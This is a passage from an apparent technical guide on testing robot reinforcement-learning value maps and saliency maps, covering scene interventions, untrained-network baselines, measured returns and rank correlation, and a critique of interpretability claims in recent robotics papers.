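The wording of a reading also determines which experiment is needed to test it. "The robot will push the red obstacle" is a claim about choice, which can be tested by running the robot. "Pushing the red obstacle brings more return" is a claim about outcome, so testing it requires measuring returns. "The robot values the push because the obstacle can move" is a claim about the reason, so testing it requires scenes in which the possible reasons would produce different maps.

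### Changing the scene

Changes are safest when made in the simulator, before it renders the image. For Xia and colleagues' robot, moving an obstacle in the simulator changes the colour image, the depth image and the floor plan together. Painting the obstacle out of the colour image alone would leave its shape in the depth image and its outline on the floor plan, a combination the network never saw in training. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues raise a similar objection to saliency methods that hide parts of the input, because the altered image may not be physically meaningful.

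A change can also alter more of the scene than the tester intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. Moving the red obstacle off the route clears the way, but it may also put the obstacle further from the robot, in worse light or out of the arm's reach. If the obstacle then goes dark on the map, any of these changes could be the cause. It can help to add a control scene in which the obstacle is at the same distance and angle as after the move but still blocks the route.

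Moving an obstacle in small steps is more informative than a single large move. If the predicted value falls steadily as the obstacle moves off the route, the layout probably affects the prediction. If the value jumps up and down from one step to the next, the network may be unreliable in scenes unlike those it trained on.

### Comparing the map and the behaviour

The tester needs the raw values, because separately rescaled pictures can't be compared. For the two obstacles, a useful measure is the lead of the red one:

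$$D(s)=\max_{a\in R}Q(s,a)-\max_{a\in G}Q(s,a)$$

Here *R* contains all pushes aimed at the red obstacle and *G* all pushes aimed at the green one. Suppose the highest predicted values are 8.0 for red and 7.6 for green, and a change to the scene lowers them to 6.0 and 5.6. Both obstacles become darker on the map because the network predicts less reward in the new scene, but red still leads green by 0.4.

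The robot should then act from the same starting point, while the program records the chosen action, the values of all competing actions and whether the motion planner found a path. Without this record, an observer can't tell whether the robot drove away because a place on the floor had a higher value or because the planner rejected its push.

### Repeating over training runs and untrained networks

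Testing one network on a hundred scenes shows what that network does, but not what the training method usually produces, since another run starts from different random weights and collects different experience. If the claim is about what "the robot learns" from a task, the test has to cover several training runs, including unsuccessful ones. Xia and colleagues trained three networks for each task, which is enough to reveal large differences but not to estimate how common a failure is.

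A single untrained network might favour red by luck, but untrained networks take almost no compute to create, so a tester can use dozens. If 50 untrained networks put their highest push value on the red obstacle in about half the scenes, while every trained network does so in nearly all of them, training must have produced the preference. If the untrained networks also favour red in most scenes, something in the architecture or the input contributes to it. For example, a red box may stand out more against the floor. The tester must apply the same masks, enlargement and colour scale to all the maps.

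### Measuring the returns

Changing the scene can test why a value is high, but only acting can show whether it is correct. *Much Ado About Noising* describes a suitable method, which its authors used to study robot policies learned from demonstrations (2025). Starting from one critical state, they sampled several actions, carried out each one, let the policy continue to the end several times and averaged the results. With a discount factor γ, the measured return of action *a* is

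$$\hat G(a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(r_0^{(j)}+\gamma r_1^{(j)}+\gamma^2 r_2^{(j)}+\dots\big)$$

where *M* is the number of runs and *j* labels each run. That study set γ to 1, but a test of a value map should use the discount factor from the robot's training.

If a system cannot save and restore a scene, a tester may be able to recreate it by replaying the actions that led to it. In *RetraQ*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replay the same opening movements up to a critical point, change the next action and let an unchanged policy finish the episode. They do this because ordinary recordings contain only one action per situation, so they reveal little about how a slightly different action would have turned out.

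The sample of actions should include the map's top choice, some of its close competitors and some actions drawn at random. *RankQ* (2026), a paper on training critics to rank actions, reports that in a cube-stacking task, two established methods were good at scoring successful actions above random or very noisy ones, but less accurate when the alternatives were only slightly noisy or had their parts rearranged. A map could therefore rank a good push above random pushes and still fail to rank it above one that narrowly fails.

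Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the map orders the sampled actions. If *d* is the difference between an action's rank on the map and its rank by measured return, and there are *n* actions without ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that the two orders are the same, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The tester should also calculate the return lost by following the map:

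$$L=\max_i \hat G(a_i)-\hat G(a_{\text{top}})$$

Rank correlation and lost return can rank the same maps differently. Suppose five pushes have returns of 10, 6, 5, 4 and 3. One map swaps only the best two, so its rank correlation is 0.9, but the robot collects 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4. Another map puts the best push first and reverses the order of the other four. Its correlation is 0, but the robot loses nothing. Correlation is more useful for reading the whole map, and lost return for checking only whether the robot chooses well.

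*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) also shows that a weak overall ranking can still lead to much better choices. A critic scored the situations that candidate actions led to when tried in copies of the environment. It put only 57% of 195 pairs in the right order. Most of the errors came from pairs with nearly equal scores, and accuracy reached 71% in the quarter with the largest gaps. When one candidate always succeeded afterwards and the other never did, the critic was right in 11 of 12 cases. Choosing by its scores raised success to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the candidates.

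The rank correlation has to be calculated separately for each scene. Suppose two actions have returns of 9 and 8 in an easy scene, and two others have returns of 2 and 1 in a hard one. A map that predicts 8 and 9 for the first pair and 1 and 2 for the second has both pairs in the wrong order, yet the rank correlation over all four actions is 0.6 because the map predicts higher returns in the easy scene. *Mulligan*, on robots that learn from their own attempts (2026), describes this problem in real critics, which could recognise successful runs and still fail to pick better actions within a situation.

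Detecting a small difference between two actions takes many runs. If the returns of individual runs have a standard deviation of 3, detecting a gap of 1 at twice the standard error takes about 72 runs of each action, and detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 7,200. In the obstacle task, a wasted push on the green obstacle should cost only about 1% of the return, which is a gap of about 0.1 if the return is near 10. Using the same random numbers for both actions can considerably reduce the number of runs needed.

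The highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high, as does the highest prediction, so the tester should use some runs to find the best action and fresh runs to measure its return. Measured returns can also fall below the predictions even where the map is correct for the best possible policy. Q-learning is meant to estimate that policy's values, but the returns come from the robot's actual policy, which may often fail later in the task.

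Measurements on a physical robot usually cover only the actions it took. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares two critics with recorded returns on five tasks in which people could step in to correct the robot. During the robot's detected mistakes, one critic's predictions were on average 0.02 to 0.11 too high, and the other's were 0.04 to 0.15 too low. But the returns all came from successful episodes that included human help. The robot would probably have earned lower returns without that help, so the first critic may have overestimated by more than these figures, and the second may not have underestimated at all.

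### A test for the red and green obstacles

One test is to swap the colours so that the heavy obstacle is red and the light one is green. If the peak stays in the same place, the network was responding to position. If it moves to the obstacle that is now red, colour matters, but this fits every explanation that involves colour, because colour was the only visible cue to weight. A robot that had learned which obstacles can move would also push the heavy one, as would a person who had learned the same rule.

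The table shows what the three explanations for the bright red obstacle predict for this swap and for four more informative tests. Learning that red obstacles move wouldn't by itself make the network assign a high value to a push, so the middle explanation assumes that the network assigns value to the movement because of its bonus.

| Change | Any red patch | Red obstacles move and earn a bonus | Moving it opens the route |
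|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the colours | Peak follows red | Peak follows red | Peak follows red |
| Move both obstacles off the route | Red keeps its lead | Red keeps its lead | Lead almost disappears |
| Replace the red obstacle with a flat red mat | Mat is bright | Mat is dark | Mat is dark |
| Place the red obstacle so that a push would block the goal | Push is bright | Push is bright | Push is dark |
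| Retrain without the bonus | Red loses its lead | Red loses its lead | Red keeps its lead |

The mat is red but has a very different shape. The depth image shows nothing to push, so only a network that relies on colour alone should predict a high value there. A low value on the mat is weaker evidence than a high one, because the network has never seen a mat and may give it a low value for no good reason. Objects of intermediate height would help show whether the value changes gradually with height.

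For the fourth test, the red obstacle could stand beside an open doorway that leads to the goal. Pushing it one way would slide it into the doorway, and pushing it the other way would do no harm. The tester has to compare the maps for the two directions, because a map of only the highest value at each pixel would hide the difference. This test is the hardest for a network that has merely linked red with reward, and passing it is the most convincing result, because the network would have to predict that the obstacle will move and that the movement will do harm.

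The results may fall between the columns, since an accurate value includes both the bonus and the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose red leads green by 0.5 when the obstacles block the route and by 0.2 when they don't. Then 0.3 of the lead depends on the layout. If the control scenes rule out distance and reach as explanations, that 0.3 is a rough estimate of how much the open route contributes.

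Retraining needs more care because it produces a different network. If the new network still favours red and reaches the goal, the bonus wasn't necessary for learning the task, but the original network may still have relied on it. If the new network doesn't favour red, it may never have learned to get through because there was no bonus to encourage its first pushes. The success rate helps to distinguish these cases, but finding out what the original network used requires the other tests.

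### Whether current robot papers include such tests

In *Revisiting Distribution Matching for State-to-Vision Policy Distillation in Laparoscopic Robotic Manipulation*, Sheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated surgical robots to handle needles and gauze from camera images. To find out which visual cues the robots relied on, they averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer and drew them as blurred heatmaps. The bright areas stayed on the gripper and the target object as they moved. The researchers concluded from this that the network had learned "task-relevant semantic representations".

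The movement is evidence that the network isn't responding to fixed places in the image. But a convolutional filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears, even if its weights are random, so an untrained network might also produce bright areas that follow the gripper. Sheng and colleagues don't report testing an untrained network for comparison, or adding an irrelevant object, such as a second shiny instrument, to see whether it would be just as bright.

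Other papers combine pictures with experiments that test a related question. In *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of summarising image features for a robot. The method whose saliency maps concentrated most on the relevant objects also had the highest average success rate on three short tasks, 90.0% against 81.1% for the next best, over three training runs. This shows that the method works well on those tasks, but not that the focus seen in the maps causes its success. On a harder task that required precise tool placement, the same method had the lowest success rate of the four.

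*Act to See, See to Act* (2025) uses saliency overlays "to reveal the policy's evidence" and treats their agreement with predicted movements as confirmation. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) goes further by comparing normal and faulty runs. In the faulty runs, the policy's attention was weaker on the target and gripper and stronger on the background. The comparison shows that this shift in attention and the faults occur together, and the paper treats it as a reason to examine the network's internal representations as well.

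Several papers use interventions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, argue that attention shows where a policy focuses but not whether that region affects its actions. They blur random parts of the image, measure how far the predicted action shifts, and score each region by the average shift across the trials in which it was blurred. They report that the share of the most influential regions lying on irrelevant background predicts how well a policy copes with new conditions. *ActGaze* (2026) also changes parts of the image and finds that the regions identified this way match the relevant parts of the scene much better than the policy's own attention does. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) changes the scene's appearance without changing the task, to find changes that disturb the robot's actions and add training examples for them.

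*NI-ACT* (2026), which describes a robot arm guided by brain signals, separates cues most carefully. A policy could easily learn to grasp the red cube and ignore the signals. To prevent this, each training layout has three coloured cubes and appears three times, once with each cube as the target, so the scene alone doesn't reveal the target. The test replaces the brain signal with one recorded for another direction and leaves everything else unchanged. If the signal drives the robot, the robot should go to a different cube. Xia and colleagues' obstacle task lacked this balance because red, light and useful always occurred together.

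These interventions measure changes in a policy's actions, but the same approach would work on a value map. Caro and Smith's box-pushing robot would be practical to test because it drives to the highest-valued pixel, runs in a simulator and has publicly available code and trained models. Its network receives object classes instead of camera colours, so a tester would learn more by moving boxes and walls. The tester could also leave the walls alone and change only the image of shortest-path distances. The walls and distances would then contradict each other, which never happens in training, so the tester would need to repeat the test with small changes. But if a bright band moved with the altered distances, that would be direct evidence that the trained network takes its route from the path-finding program.
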